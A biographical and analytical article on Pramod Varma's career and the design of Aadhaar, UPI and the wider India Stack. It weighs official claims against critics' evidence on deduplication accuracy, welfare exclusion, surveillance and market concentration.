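# Pramod Varma: a career from Aadhaar to the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure

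## Training, software companies and the move to UIDAI, to 2009

Pramod Varma is an Indian computer scientist who designed much of the architecture behind India's public digital systems. He was chief architect of Aadhaar, the 12-digit identity number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) links to a person's fingerprints, irises and face. He then helped design UPI, the country's instant-payment system, and its systems for signing and storing documents. Later he was chief technology officer of the EkStep Foundation, an education non-profit, and a co-creator of Beckn, which lets buyers' and sellers' apps trade without a central marketplace. Before Aadhaar, he worked in commercial software for fifteen years, mostly at a supply-chain firm near Boston and the larger company that bought it.

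The dates below come from Stackforce's *Pramod Varma*, a copy of his LinkedIn profile, which still listed the last three positions as current in spring 2026.

| Dates | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | Infosys | Member, Education and Research |
| 1997–2005 | Yantra Corporation | Co-founder and vice president of technology |
| 2005–2009 | Sterling Commerce | Vice president of research and chief technology architect |
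| August 2009–February 2022 | UIDAI | Chief architect |
| February 2015–March 2026 | EkStep Foundation | Chief technology officer |
| From October 2019 | Foundation for Interoperability in Digital Economy (FIDE) | Co-founder |
| From April 2023 | Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure (CDPI) | Co-chair |
| From January 2025 | Networks for Humanity | Co-founder and chief architect |

Varma calls the kind of system he builds digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which public bodies and companies build their own services. In *EP57 Digital Identity 02*, a 2023 Microsoft podcast interview, he contrasted DPI with how governments usually computerise. A ministry that wants to digitise agriculture, for example, writes a strategy, puts the whole job out to tender and hires a vendor to deliver a finished solution. This approach assumes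 the ministry knows what will work some years ahead. With DPI, the state supplies a few reusable parts and leaves companies and civil society to build the finished services.

Such parts need agreed ways to connect. An API (application programming interface) is a defined way for one program to request data or an action from another. For example, a shop's website can use a courier's API to get a delivery price. An open protocol, such as those used for email, is a published set of rules that lets independently built systems exchange messages without a common owner. Open-source software has code that anyone may read, reuse and change. A digital signature is a value that the signer's software computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the document and whether it has changed since.

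### Education and Infosys

Varma grew up in a small town in Kerala and went to school in Malayalam. In *Pramod Varma... on digital architecture and creating hope*, an episode of *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, he said that he did not speak a sentence of English until he was 16 to 18 and did not attend a top college. He holds a doctorate and a master's degree in computer science and a second master's in applied mathematics. In Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026), the transcript of a speech at the India AI Impact Summit, he said that his master's was in AI and dated it to 1989, presumably meaning the computer science degree. The biography that FIDE publishes lists all three degrees but no university or thesis title.

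His first employer was Infosys, the Indian software-services company that Nandan Nilekani had co-founded. He worked in its education and research group from 1994, according to the profile. PM Power Consulting's *Abstract, Isolate, Interface & Automate with Dr Pramod Varma* reports that he taught academically strong students and belonged to a team that had built an internet-banking module and a web application server as early as 1995. Varma recalls coding for the web in 1994, when the browser was Mosaic and Netscape had not yet been released.

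### Yantra and Sterling Commerce

Yantra began in 1995 as a spin-off of Infosys, with its headquarters in Tewksbury, a suburb of Boston. Varma's profile lists him as a co-founder from January 1997, more than a year after the company began. PM Power Consulting credits him with a key part in building the founding team, which fits the dates better. Yantra was still a subsidiary in Infosys's accounts for fiscal 1998. Venugopal reported in *US Funds Pick 20% Stake In Infosys Arm Yantra* that American venture investors put $6 million into the loss-making company in October 1998, reducing Infosys's stake from 74% to 54%.

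Yantra sold distributed order management software, which helps a business fill an order from several sources, such as its own warehouses, a partner's stock or a supplier who ships direct. *Sterling Commerce moving into supply chain apps by acquiring Yantra* (2004) describes the product as a way to choose dynamically, for each order, among fulfilment centres, channel partners and carriers, whether or not they belong to the same firm. The software was for getting existing stock to customers, not for deciding when to reorder it. CRN's *Sterling Commerce Buys Supply-Chain Software Maker For $170 Million* adds that users could follow orders, inventory and shipments in real time. One customer was EthnicGrocer.com, a Chicago company selling ingredients from around the world. According to a Yantra announcement that Just Food carried, the software processed returns and handled each line of an order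 separately, so that one basket could draw on several suppliers.

Software of this kind has to work with the systems that each customer and its partners already run, and it has to keep working through years of upgrades. Varma therefore exposed every function through an interface. In Prime Venture Partners' *He quit his own company to build Aadhaar, UPI, ONDC for India*, he said that Yantra had about 1,000 APIs by 1999, before his team used the term. The number is his own recollection, but his approach is better documented. PM Power Consulting lists among the rules he has since taught that an architect should define the interfaces first, and should "design for a decade, implement for today". Varma himself connects this experience to Aadhaar. He told Prime Venture Partners that engineers from private companies already knew about platforms that other people's programs could call, while officials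 asked what that meant.

He moved back to India in 2003 to start an engineering centre for Yantra in Bengaluru. In December 2004 Sterling Commerce agreed to buy the company for $170 million in cash, according to eWeek's *Sterling Commerce Buys Yantra for $170 Million* (2004). Yantra employed more than 250 people by then, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *B2B connectivity specialist adds supply chain fulfillment suite*. Sterling, then a subsidiary of the telephone company SBC Communications, ran electronic data interchange, the exchange of orders and invoices between companies' computers in standard formats. Yantra gave it a product for fulfilling those orders, which it could sell to its large base of existing customers.

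Infosys still held 16% of the shares at the time of the sale, which would have meant about $27 million on a proportional split. An official told Business Standard to expect only $8–10 million, because later investors held preference shares and would be paid first. Varma calls the sale a good exit. He stayed at Sterling as chief technology architect until 2009.

### India in 2009

A large part of India's population then lacked bank accounts and formal paperwork, though how large is less certain than the usual figures suggest. Varma told *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing* that 17% of Indians had access to a bank account in 2009, then said "sub 20%" a little later in the same conversation. The Microsoft interview gives less than 17%, and the Computer History Museum's *Digitizing India* (2024), a report of a talk he gave there, gives less than 15%. None of the three cites a survey, and all the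 figures come from Varma. The World Bank's first Global Findex survey, from 2011, found that 35% of Indian adults had accounts. Two years of growth explain some of the difference, and so would a count that included children, but 17% looks too low as a share of adults.

Indians did have identification cards before Aadhaar, although the museum's report says they had none. Ram Sewak Sharma, the civil servant who became UIDAI's first chief executive, recalled in Prime Venture Partners' *The Aadhaar Story* (2021) that sceptics asked why the country needed another identity when it had voter cards, ration cards, driving licences and passports. Varma says, more precisely, that fewer than 20% of people had an identity document that was portable across the country. A bank in another state could therefore reject a migrant worker's papers.

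Banks had little reason to try harder. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, regulators tightened the rules against terrorist financing, and banks' "know your customer" (KYC) checks became stricter and more expensive. A check cost about the same for a rich customer as for a poor one. Varma puts the cost at $25 a person, while the museum gives $10 for opening a bank account, so a bank immediately lost money on someone who would deposit $5. Sanjay Swamy, an investor who had volunteered on Aadhaar, said a check cost a mutual fund about 1,500 rupees, so a customer had to invest at least 300,000 rupees to be worth serving. Even then, the check cost 0.5% of the investment. Only 2% of adults took part in the capital market, by Varma's account, and many small traders borrowed from moneylenders at 80% interest or more.

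Meanwhile the government was spending about $50 billion a year on subsidies for food, farmers, pensioners and pregnant women. According to the museum's report, some of the money never arrived because thieves took it, or it passed through middlemen or went elsewhere. Neither the report nor Varma, in the Microsoft interview, estimates the share lost. Varma argued that the state could not pay people directly if they had no account, and that they could not open one if they could not cheaply prove who they were.

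### Nilekani's appointment and the first team

Sharma recalled that between 2006 and 2009 a group of ministers under Pranab Mukherjee considered unique identities for families below the poverty line and recommended an independent authority to issue them. In June 2009 newspapers reported that Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had invited Nilekani to lead the authority, UIDAI. The post carried cabinet rank, and the target was to issue numbers to 600 million people in four years. Nilekani had argued for the importance of identity in his 2008 book *Imagining India*.

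The new authority was attached to the Planning Commission, and the Home Ministry objected that identity was a security matter and should be under its control. Varma considered this placement one of the project's original ideas. He said other countries had built identity systems to control borders and citizenship, while this one was meant to let people open accounts and claim benefits. He goes too far in calling it the first of its kind anywhere, and offers no comparison with other countries to support the claim.

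Varma read the news in the *Deccan Herald*, a Bengaluru newspaper. He had read Nilekani's book but had not been in touch with him since about 1995. Through a mutual contact, he arranged to see Nilekani at home. Nilekani tried to talk him out of joining. He pointed out that Varma was running the technology of a successful product company, and that he might himself be back from Delhi in six months doing something else. Varma said he was certain. He left Sterling and joined as a volunteer, in July 2009 according to PM Power Consulting and in August according to his profile.

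Raj Mashruwala and Srikanth Nadhamuni had joined the project before Varma. Nadhamuni, an engineer, had worked at Silicon Graphics and the health-information company WebMD before moving to India in 2002. There he and Nilekani founded the eGovernments Foundation to bring digital systems to Indian cities. In *Srikanth Nadhamuni*, he describes himself as Aadhaar's founding chief technology officer and says he helped set up its technology centre in Bengaluru. Before the centre opened, the group worked in his house. According to the museum's report, the core team had five members.

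Sharma led the officials. He had taken a mathematics degree at IIT Kanpur and joined the Indian Administrative Service, and as a district magistrate in Bihar in the 1980s he wrote programs to match stolen guns with recovered ones. At 45 he took two years off for a master's in computer science at the University of California, because he thought it unfair to lecture programmers who could not contradict him. Swamy remembers him arriving at the technology centre with a pen drive, saying he had been writing code since four in the morning and asking Varma to look at his changes. Sharma later wrote a doctoral thesis on the project for IIT Delhi, *Identity Schemes for Citizens* (Sharma, 2018).

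K. Ganga, the first chief financial officer, went through more than 200 of the letters and emails from people who wanted to take part. According to *How Aadhaar got its identity* (Aiyar, 2017), employees came on sabbatical from technology companies, others came as volunteers, and Nilekani often paid for their flights and hotels himself. The engineers started out in a fourth-floor apartment on Bengaluru's Outer Ring Road, which made visiting vendors doubt that this was a government project. The Delhi staff squeezed into a small office in the Planning Commission's building.

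The two groups did not get on at first. People from companies emailed half-formed ideas to everyone, while officials expected ideas to go through the proper channels. Shankar Maruwada, one of the early members, told Aiyar that each side judged the other by where it came from, and that he had been wrong to think companies more transparent than the government. They also argued over whether UIDAI should recruit openly or keep finding experts itself. Nilekani, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the government had enough talent. Sharma, who had attended a Hindi-medium school and owed his career to an open examination, held out for open recruitment and won. Nilekani wanted purchases made "yesterday", but Ganga insisted on full procedure because public spending was open to scrutiny, and promised to design the tenders to meet his deadlines.

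Varma later told Prime Venture Partners that he had been naive. He and his colleagues arrived with a Bengaluru engineer's confidence that a good product team could do anything, and had no idea what it took to get a project of this size past auditors, parliament and right-to-information requests. He came to think that officials were slow by design because the money they spent was not theirs.

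## Designing Aadhaar, 2009 to 2014, and the dispute that followed

UIDAI had the narrow job of giving every resident of India a number and making sure that nobody received two. Varma, Nadhamuni, Sanjay Jain and Vivek Raghavan were the main writers of the technical papers describing how it did this, including UIDAI's *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014). An Aadhaar number only lets a bank, ration shop or government office confirm that people are who they say they are. It does not prove citizenship or a right to any benefit.

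### Enrolment

A farm worker with no proof of identity or address can enrol at a camp in her village if an authorised "introducer" who already has a number vouches for her. The state government has hired a local agency to run the camp, with operators whom UIDAI has approved. The operator types in her name, gender, address and date of birth, or her age if she does not know the date. A second screen faces her so that she can spot mistakes, and if she cannot read, the operator reads the details aloud. The operator then scans ten fingerprints and both irises, takes a photograph, and signs the record with their own fingerprint. If she has a missing finger, a supervisor signs as well.

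Many camps had no reliable connection, so the record might stay on a contractor's laptop for days. UIDAI's software therefore encrypts it in memory before writing it to disk. The software generates a random key, encrypts the record with it, and then encrypts that key with one of UIDAI's public keys. Only the matching private key, which UIDAI keeps in a protected device, can reverse this, so neither the contractor nor someone who stole the laptop could open the files.

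The agency later uploads the 3 to 5 megabyte file to a UIDAI data centre. Software there checks for tampering and confirms that the operator was certified. It then looks for innocent duplicates, since people often enrol again when their letter is slow to arrive. It finds records with similar names and addresses and compares their fingerprints with the worker's. If none match, her record goes on to full deduplication, which compares it with the records of everyone already enrolled. Once she passes, UIDAI assigns her a number and posts it to her.

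Eleven of the twelve digits in an Aadhaar number are random, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors. The designers kept birth dates and district codes out of the number. A district code would become misleading if the holder moved, and any clerk who saw it could tell where she came from.

### Why deduplication is the hard part

Confirming the identity of a known person takes one comparison. Enrolling a new one takes as many comparisons as there are people on file, because she might already be there under another name. With 600 million records and 1.5 million enrolments a day, the sum is:

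1,500,000 × 600,000,000 = 9 × 10^14

That is 900 trillion person-to-person comparisons a day, and each can involve ten fingers and two irises. UIDAI's own figure of 600 trillion is based on 1 million enrolments.

The computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, points out that the work grows with the square of the population. Comparing every pair among 1.4 billion people once takes about 10^18 comparisons, which he says no amount of hardware can erase. But the volume was manageable, since 600 trillion comparisons a day would finish the job in about four and a half years. Accuracy is the harder problem, because even a minute chance of a false match adds up when the software repeats the comparison hundreds of millions of times for each newcomer.

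Fingerprints alone were not good enough, partly because manual labour wears them down. UIDAI's biometrics committee expected ten fingerprints and a face photograph to be about 95% accurate for a population of 1.2 billion, and suggested adding iris scans. UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, a January 2012 report, describes the trial that followed in rural Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka and Bihar. Between March and June 2010, staff enrolled about 75,000 people and enrolled 60,000 of them again three weeks later, so they knew which records should match. In an analysis of 40,000 people, fingerprints and irises together were more than ten times as accurate as either alone. Zelazny, in a case study for the Center for Global Development, also credits the combination with improving accuracy and inclusion.

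UIDAI bought matching software from three companies. It paid them per successful deduplication and gave more work to those that performed better. When one company's software flagged a duplicate, the other two companies' software checked it, and staff reviewed unclear cases. Each confirmed duplicate also tested the other two programs.

UIDAI measured the following error rates at the end of 2011, when the database held 84 million records. The last column applies them to larger numbers.

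| Error | Published rate | What the rate implies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a new person as a duplicate | 0.057% of enrolments | 570 people a day at 1 million enrolments, 855 at 1.5 million |
| Missing a real duplicate | 0.035% of duplicates | About 2,100 extra numbers, if 0.5% of 1.2 billion enrolments are duplicates |
| Failing to capture usable biometrics | 0.14% of people | About 1.7 million of 1.2 billion people, whom staff must check by other means |

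The first rate should rise as the database grows. If each comparison keeps the same chance of a false match, the system would wrongly flag about 0.8% of newcomers once the database reached 1.2 billion people, or 8,000 a day at 1 million enrolments a day. Because the rate would climb to that level gradually, the total over the whole programme would be nearly 5 million people. The other companies' software would clear many of them, and UIDAI could require a closer match, but it would then miss more real duplicates.

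The second rate may be too favourable for a different reason. UIDAI could not count the duplicates it had missed, and Nadhamuni noted in a slide presentation that the duplicates used to calculate the rate seemed to have better images than the general population.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later found that UIDAI had issued numbers to different residents with the same biometric data, which indicated flaws in deduplication. According to Banerjee, the auditor also noted that the "99.9 percent accuracy" figure was UIDAI's own, and no outside body has had access to the live database to test it. UIDAI introduced a new AI-based matching system in 2026 to improve speed and accuracy.

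### Authentication and eKYC

When the farm worker later collects subsidised grain, the shopkeeper enters her number and scans her finger. The device encrypts the scan and sends it to UIDAI, whose server compares it with her enrolment data and returns yes or no. The shopkeeper can also check whether the name she gave is correct, but cannot request her address. If she has registered a mobile phone, she can use a six-digit code instead of a fingerprint.

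A bank opening an account needs the customer's details as well as confirmation of her identity. Through eKYC, an electronic know-your-customer check, UIDAI sends the bank her name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph once she has authenticated herself. UIDAI signs the file digitally, and she must authenticate again for each new request. UIDAI's *Identity & Digital Frontiers*, a 2026 slide presentation, says eKYC cut the cost of a check from $6–9 to $0.03.

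### The design choices

Varma told Microsoft that UIDAI had about 150 people, 20 of them on the technology team. An organisation that small needed a simple design and had to leave most of the work to others.

A committee under N. Vittal decided that Aadhaar would collect each person's name, gender, address and date of birth or age, with phone and email optional. It left out caste, religion and income. Varma explains that asking fewer questions excludes fewer people and leaves UIDAI with less data to protect. He estimates that half of India's people do not know their date of birth. Aadhaar records each name in a single field because some Indians have one short name and others have names of seven or eight words.

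Varma asked engineers across the industry how they had built large systems, and borrowed the cloud companies' practice of linking many ordinary servers. This let UIDAI buy servers from any supplier as the database grew, and take advantage of falling prices.

Open-source components let UIDAI's engineers fix a slow part themselves instead of waiting for a supplier. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* calls the technology "proprietary, non-modular". "Proprietary" is fair for the matching software, which UIDAI bought from companies, and using open-source parts does not make the whole system open source. "Non-modular" is harder to defend, since UIDAI designed the system so that it could replace any one of the three suppliers.

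Open APIs let any certified scanner work with the enrolment software. They also let banks and welfare departments build their own services on Aadhaar authentication without UIDAI having to understand banking or grain distribution.

Enrolment partners received about 40 rupees for each number generated. They supplied the laptops, scanners and local staff, and UIDAI supplied the software. Varma says this avoided all capital spending, but that can only be true of the field operation, because UIDAI had to equip two data centres. He acknowledges that paying per number also rewarded speed. UIDAI tried to protect quality by recording how long operators spent on each screen and how often they repeated a scan. Even so, the auditor found that numbers issued on faulty biometrics and documents remained in the database.

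### Rollout, scale and cost

UIDAI generated its first numbers in August 2010 and launched the programme on 29 September in the village of Tembhali, Maharashtra. The Computer History Museum reports that reaching the first million people took 260 days, after which the pace rose to 1.5 million a day. By March 2014 UIDAI had issued 600 million numbers and had about 30,000 enrolment stations in the field. It issued the billionth number in April 2016. Varma says the programme reached a billion people in six and a half years, so he must be counting from the project's start in 2009.

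In March 2026, the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026) put the number of living holders at about 1.34 billion. That September, UIDAI's chairperson, Neelkanth Mishra, said that daily authentications had risen from 70 million to 100 million and that UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million (Kanchwala, 2026, *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents*). The 2014 architecture had a tested capacity of 100 million.

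The published costs measure different things. The 40 rupees, about half a dollar by Varma's conversion, covers only the payment to an enrolment partner. The museum's figure of about $2 per person in the system has no breakdown but presumably includes much more than enrolment. UIDAI's figure of 3 cents is the price of one KYC check, and the museum's 10 cents, down from $10, is for opening a bank account.

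### Exclusion from welfare

Fingerprint scanners sometimes reject the right person. In slides hosted by NIST, the American standards agency, UIDAI's engineers put the false rejection rate below 1% when people use their two best fingers and below 2.5% when they use one. Those rates apply to 98.2% of the population, and the remaining 1.8% would now be about 24 million people. UIDAI's 2026 slides give an average of 90 million authentications a day, 71% of them biometric. A 1% error rate on the biometric ones would mean about 640,000 wrongful rejections a day, though many people would succeed on another attempt and face scans have their own error rate.

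Usha Ramanathan (2026), an Indian lawyer who works on poverty and rights, says in *AI for Development* that campaigners predicted old people, manual workers and people who handle chemicals would have trouble with Aadhaar, and that all of those predictions came true. She also describes the death of a child whose parents could not link Aadhaar to their food rations. Her broader complaint is that "it was up to people to make it work."

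The best field evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the introduction of biometric checks in the subsidised food programme. For the first stage, they ran a randomised experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries, with some areas getting the checks before others. They reported in a 2020 working paper that the checks alone did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that failed to reach its intended recipients, but cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an ID with the programme.

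In the second stage, officials used records of authenticated sales to decide how much grain to send each shop. Corruption then fell, but so did the benefits people received. Over the course of the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. The second stage was not randomised, so its effects are harder to separate from other changes. Banerjee reports that other economists dispute any favourable reading and call the reform "pain without gain".

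Varma's defence of minimal data addresses only part of this objection, because collecting little data makes it easier to get an Aadhaar number but does not help a labourer whose fingerprint fails at the shop. UIDAI advised agencies to allow several attempts, help people find which finger scanned most reliably and provide a backup method. But the design left the use of Aadhaar to the agencies, so they decided whether to follow this advice.

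### Surveillance and the shared number

In September 2016 about 33 people from industry, universities, the press and civil society met in Delhi to discuss Aadhaar's technology. SFLC.in, the legal group that co-organised the meeting, reported in its *Summary Report* (2016) that participants thought the system looked strong against outside attackers but weaker against insiders. UIDAI held all the keys, had no well-defined procedure for approving inspections of the data, and had no outside certification of its code. Participants also worried that police could use the biometric database and the log of authentications for mass surveillance. They recommended an independent auditor with legal powers.

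Varma accepts that people had good reason to ask about surveillance. He told Microsoft that Aadhaar survived the dispute because of "data minimalism" and a "very well-contained purpose". His claim holds for the central database. UIDAI does not store passport, tax, driving-licence or bank account numbers, although a bank can record a customer's Aadhaar number. UIDAI's log shows which agency authenticated a person and when, but not why.

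This does much less to address the second danger, which Banerjee regards as the main flaw in the design. Aadhaar is one permanent identifier that banks, phone companies, tax officials and welfare offices all use. Any two of them that store the number can match their records without going through UIDAI. The 2014 architecture paper promotes this use, saying the number could give a state a view of each resident across several schemes, or link credit records. Elsewhere it says that combining separate databases would take "massive effort" and should follow due process of law, but India did not pass a general data-protection law until 2023.

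Banerjee prefers identifiers that each serve a limited purpose. He also argues that eKYC blurs proving who you are with agreeing to a particular transaction. UIDAI has moved some way towards limited-purpose identifiers. Its app now lets people prove, for example, that they are over 18 without showing their other details. This reduces what a hotel or concert hall learns, but it does not remove the Aadhaar numbers that other organisations already hold.

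Ramanathan doubts that Aadhaar was ever meant for welfare. She says campaigners asked in 2009 which companies would get the data and what they would do with it, and still have no answers. She calls Aadhaar "practically mandatory". UIDAI's strategy made enrolment voluntary but let governments require the number for their own services, so refusing it could mean giving up a benefit.

### The savings claim

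UIDAI says that Aadhaar-linked payments saved the government about $90 billion up to March 2024. Banerjee cites the economist Reetika Khera, who traced one widely quoted savings figure to its source and found that it was the total amount transferred, not the amount of fraud prevented. A fall in the number of beneficiaries does not prove that fraud was prevented either, since some of the people removed may have been eligible. No independent study has separated the eligible people who were removed from the ineligible ones.

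Banerjee considers a randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh, covering 157 sub-districts and about 19 million people, the strongest evidence for biometric welfare payments. Smartcards there reduced delays and leakage. But that programme began in 2006 and used a state database, so it supports biometric payment in general and provides little evidence about a single national number. Fingerprints also cannot stop theft from a warehouse, or a dealer who authenticates a customer correctly and then hands over too little grain.

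### The 2018 judgment

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, began the main court challenge in 2012, when Aadhaar still had no law of its own. Parliament passed one in 2016. In 2017, nine Supreme Court judges ruled in the same case that privacy is a fundamental right. In September 2018, a bench of five upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one.

The majority allowed the government to require Aadhaar for subsidies and benefits paid from central funds, and for income-tax filings. It struck down the rules that made people link the number to bank accounts and mobile phones, and the part of the Act that let private companies demand authentication under a contract. The judges also barred schools from requiring Aadhaar for admission and cut the time UIDAI could keep authentication records from five years to six months. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, the dissenter, would have struck down the whole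 Act. He held that the government had wrongly passed it as a money bill, which the upper house of Parliament cannot block.

Banerjee says the majority relied heavily on the claim that Aadhaar prevents duplicate identities, and thought this justified the scheme even if some genuine beneficiaries lost out. The auditor's findings on duplicates came after the judgment. Varma treats the outcome as vindicating the design, but the judges had removed several of the uses that critics opposed, so Aadhaar's purpose was better limited after the ruling than before it.

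In 2019 Parliament partly reversed that restriction by letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with the customer's consent. By 2026 UIDAI had approved 660 organisations to authenticate people, including 311 banks, insurers, phone companies and similar businesses. These organisations keep their own authentication logs for two years and then archive them for another five.

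## India Stack and the DIKSHA school platform, from 2014

Aadhaar could confirm who a person was, but anyone applying for a loan or a job also has to sign forms, show certificates and receive money. In the keynote that Digital Watch transcribed, Varma called 2014 "seminal" because he was designing systems for all three at the same time. eSign lets people sign documents online, DigiLocker gives them official documents in digital form, and UPI (Unified Payments Interface) moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. Together with Aadhaar and a later scheme for sharing personal data, these systems make up India Stack.

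Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014 and kept Aadhaar, although his party's rivals had started it. His Digital India programme gave the new systems political support.

Varma told Microsoft that the aim was to make services "presence-less", paperless and cashless. A labourer who must travel to an office and queue loses a day's wages, and Aadhaar authentication could make the trip unnecessary. Paper proof of a degree or of poverty was expensive to check, and cash was expensive to handle. Varma estimated that fewer than 30 million of India's 1.3 billion people made digital payments. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2016) called the obstacle in finance a *kagaz ka pahad*, Hindi for a mountain of paper.

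Varma gives this approach much of the credit for the spread of bank accounts. According to *The Rise of the India Stack*, a summary of one of his talks by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, he cited a Bank for International Settlements study as finding that India would otherwise have needed up to five decades to raise the share of people with accounts from 17% to 80%. He probably meant *The design of digital financial infrastructure*, which D'Silva, Filková and colleagues (2019) wrote for the bank. The 17% starting figure is doubtful, and the government's Jan Dhan campaign to open basic accounts deserves part of the credit.

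### eSign and DigiLocker

An ordinary digital signature requires a secret key, which the signer has to keep safe, often on a USB device. With eSign, the signer doesn't have to keep a key. Suppose a tenant is signing a rental agreement on a website. The site computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word of the agreement, and sends it to a licensed signing company. The tenant then proves her identity with her Aadhaar number and a code sent to her phone. The company creates a key for her, signs the hash with it, attaches a certificate bearing her name and destroys the key.

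She never has to look after a key, so the method suits people who have never owned a computer. But she must trust the company to use the key only once. Someone who had both her phone and her Aadhaar number might also be able to sign as her.

DigiLocker uses digital signatures for certificates. A university signs a graduate's degree record and makes it available through the service. The graduate logs in, fetches the record and shares it with an employer, whose software checks the signature, so nobody needs to call the registrar. The signature doesn't prove that the record is accurate, and if an official signs a false income certificate, DigiLocker will deliver it with a valid signature.

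The IT ministry runs DigiLocker. Egon Zehnder reports that it has more than 175 million users and about 6 billion documents, while a biography of Varma on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) website lists 250 million users and nearly 6.5 billion documents. Neither source reports how often employers or banks accept these documents in place of paper.

### How a UPI payment works

In 2015 India had about 20 million credit cards and 2 million places that accepted digital payments, according to *India Stack* (Raghavan, Jain and Varma, 2019), an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company that runs payment systems for the banks, wanted a system cheap enough for very small purchases. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) gave every bank and app the same message format for sending or requesting money.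 It also replaced account numbers with addresses of the form name@entity. One person can have several addresses for the same account, and the company that issues an address does not have to be the bank that holds the money.

Suppose Asha owes a grocer called Ravi 240 rupees. She has an account at ICICI Bank and uses Google Pay. He banks with the State Bank of India and uses PhonePe.

1. Asha scans Ravi's QR code, which contains his UPI address, and enters the amount and her PIN.
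2. Google Pay sends the instruction, with the PIN encrypted, to NPCI through a partner bank.
3. NPCI looks up the address and finds that it belongs to an account at the State Bank of India.
4. NPCI asks ICICI Bank to debit Asha. The bank checks her PIN and balance and takes 240 rupees from her account.
5. NPCI instructs the State Bank of India to credit Ravi with 240 rupees.
6. NPCI confirms the payment to both apps, usually within seconds. The banks settle what they owe each other later, in batches.

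The 2019 article calls this a four-party model, with the two banks and the two apps as the parties. Asha can change apps without changing banks. A company building a payment app no longer has to negotiate with each bank separately, which is why Google, Samsung and WhatsApp could all enter the market quickly.

NPCI also lets people without smartphones pay by dialling \*99# on a basic phone and using a text menu, or by authorising the payment with a fingerprint on the merchant's device.

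UPI handled 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, 21% more than a year earlier, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). October's total was 25.47 billion. November's payments were worth 31.13 trillion rupees, an average of about 1,260 rupees each. India's central bank found that UPI accounted for 86.7% of payments by number in the first half of 2026 but only 9.6% by value. Banks and businesses send large sums through another system, which carried 68.3% of the value, according to IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

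The Computer History Museum reports 13.5 billion transactions worth $2 trillion for the whole of 2023, while the ITU biography gives 13.5 billion a month. The monthly figure must be right, because the museum's numbers would make the average payment about $148, or roughly 12,000 rupees. The central bank's average was 1,848 rupees in 2021 and 1,313 in 2025. The museum seems to have paired a month's transactions with a year's value.

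Varma's count of users may also be too high. He told Microsoft in 2023 that 500 million people were making digital payments, but in October 2026 Sameer Nigam, PhonePe's chief executive, put the number of UPI users at 450 million.

### Open rails and monopoly

The museum reports that UPI's designers made it open to prevent monopolies. In October 2026, ten years after the launch, PhonePe started 45.1% of UPI payments and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. American regulators call a market highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800, and these two apps alone bring UPI to about 3,050.

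NPCI evidently did not think openness was enough, and in November 2020 it announced that no app could handle more than 30% of payments. It gave the existing leaders until the end of 2022 to comply. An app over the limit would have to stop signing up new users, but its current users could keep making payments. NPCI has since extended the deadline twice, first to the end of 2024 and then to the end of 2026, and Business Standard's sources expect a third extension.

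PhonePe's executives say the cap is unnecessary. Nigam argues that 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI and that nothing stops a rival from recruiting them. His co-founder Rahul Chari says users can switch apps and calls the risk of a system-wide failure "a solved engineering problem".

Chari is right that switching is easy, and this limits how badly PhonePe could treat its customers. But tens of millions of people would still find it hard to switch on the day of an outage. Nigam overlooks the cost of recruiting customers. Merchants currently pay no fee on UPI payments, so a small app has little income to spend on finding users, while PhonePe and Google Pay already have theirs. NPCI planned to bring back a merchant fee on some payments on 15 October 2026, partly in the hope of helping smaller apps, but postponed it until after the Diwali festival and had set no new date by the end of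 November. The two leaders' combined share has nevertheless fallen, from 85.1% in October 2024 to 77%.

NPCI's own position is closer to a monopoly. Varma told Egon Zehnder that UPI was "a protocol play" rather than a platform, and compared it to a highway that more than 350 banks can use. But unlike email, which has no central operator, UPI routes every payment through NPCI, which also writes the rules. Most people still choose the same two apps, although UPI has made it easy to leave a dominant one.

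### Sharing data by consent

The fourth part of India Stack is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which lets people send their own records from one organisation to another. A shopkeeper applying for a loan can ask her bank to send six months of statements to the lender. A licensed intermediary, called an account aggregator, records what she has agreed to share, for what purpose and for how long, then passes on the encrypted data, which it cannot read. *Data by People, for People* (Tiwari, Packer and Matthan, 2023) presents such systems as returning control of data to individuals. Varma argues that companies that use customers' data should also give it back to them. DEPA makes it easier for a small trader to prove her income, but someone who badly needs a loan is in a weak position to refuse a lender's request for data.

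The 2019 article describes a related change to Aadhaar that lets people give a temporary virtual ID instead of their Aadhaar number. UIDAI also sends each organisation a different token for the same person, so two organisations cannot use the tokens to match their records. This answers the objection that one shared number links every database, at least for organisations that do not already hold the number.

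### Who designed India Stack

Biographies of Varma tend to give him most of the credit. The ITU calls him chief architect of most of India's digital public infrastructure, including eSign, DigiLocker and UPI, and Egon Zehnder calls him the former chief architect of India Stack. The profile that Stackforce copied has more precise wording, and says he held the role "both formally and informally". His formal post was at UIDAI. The profile lists none at NPCI or the IT ministry, so for the other systems the title describes his work rather than a position he held.

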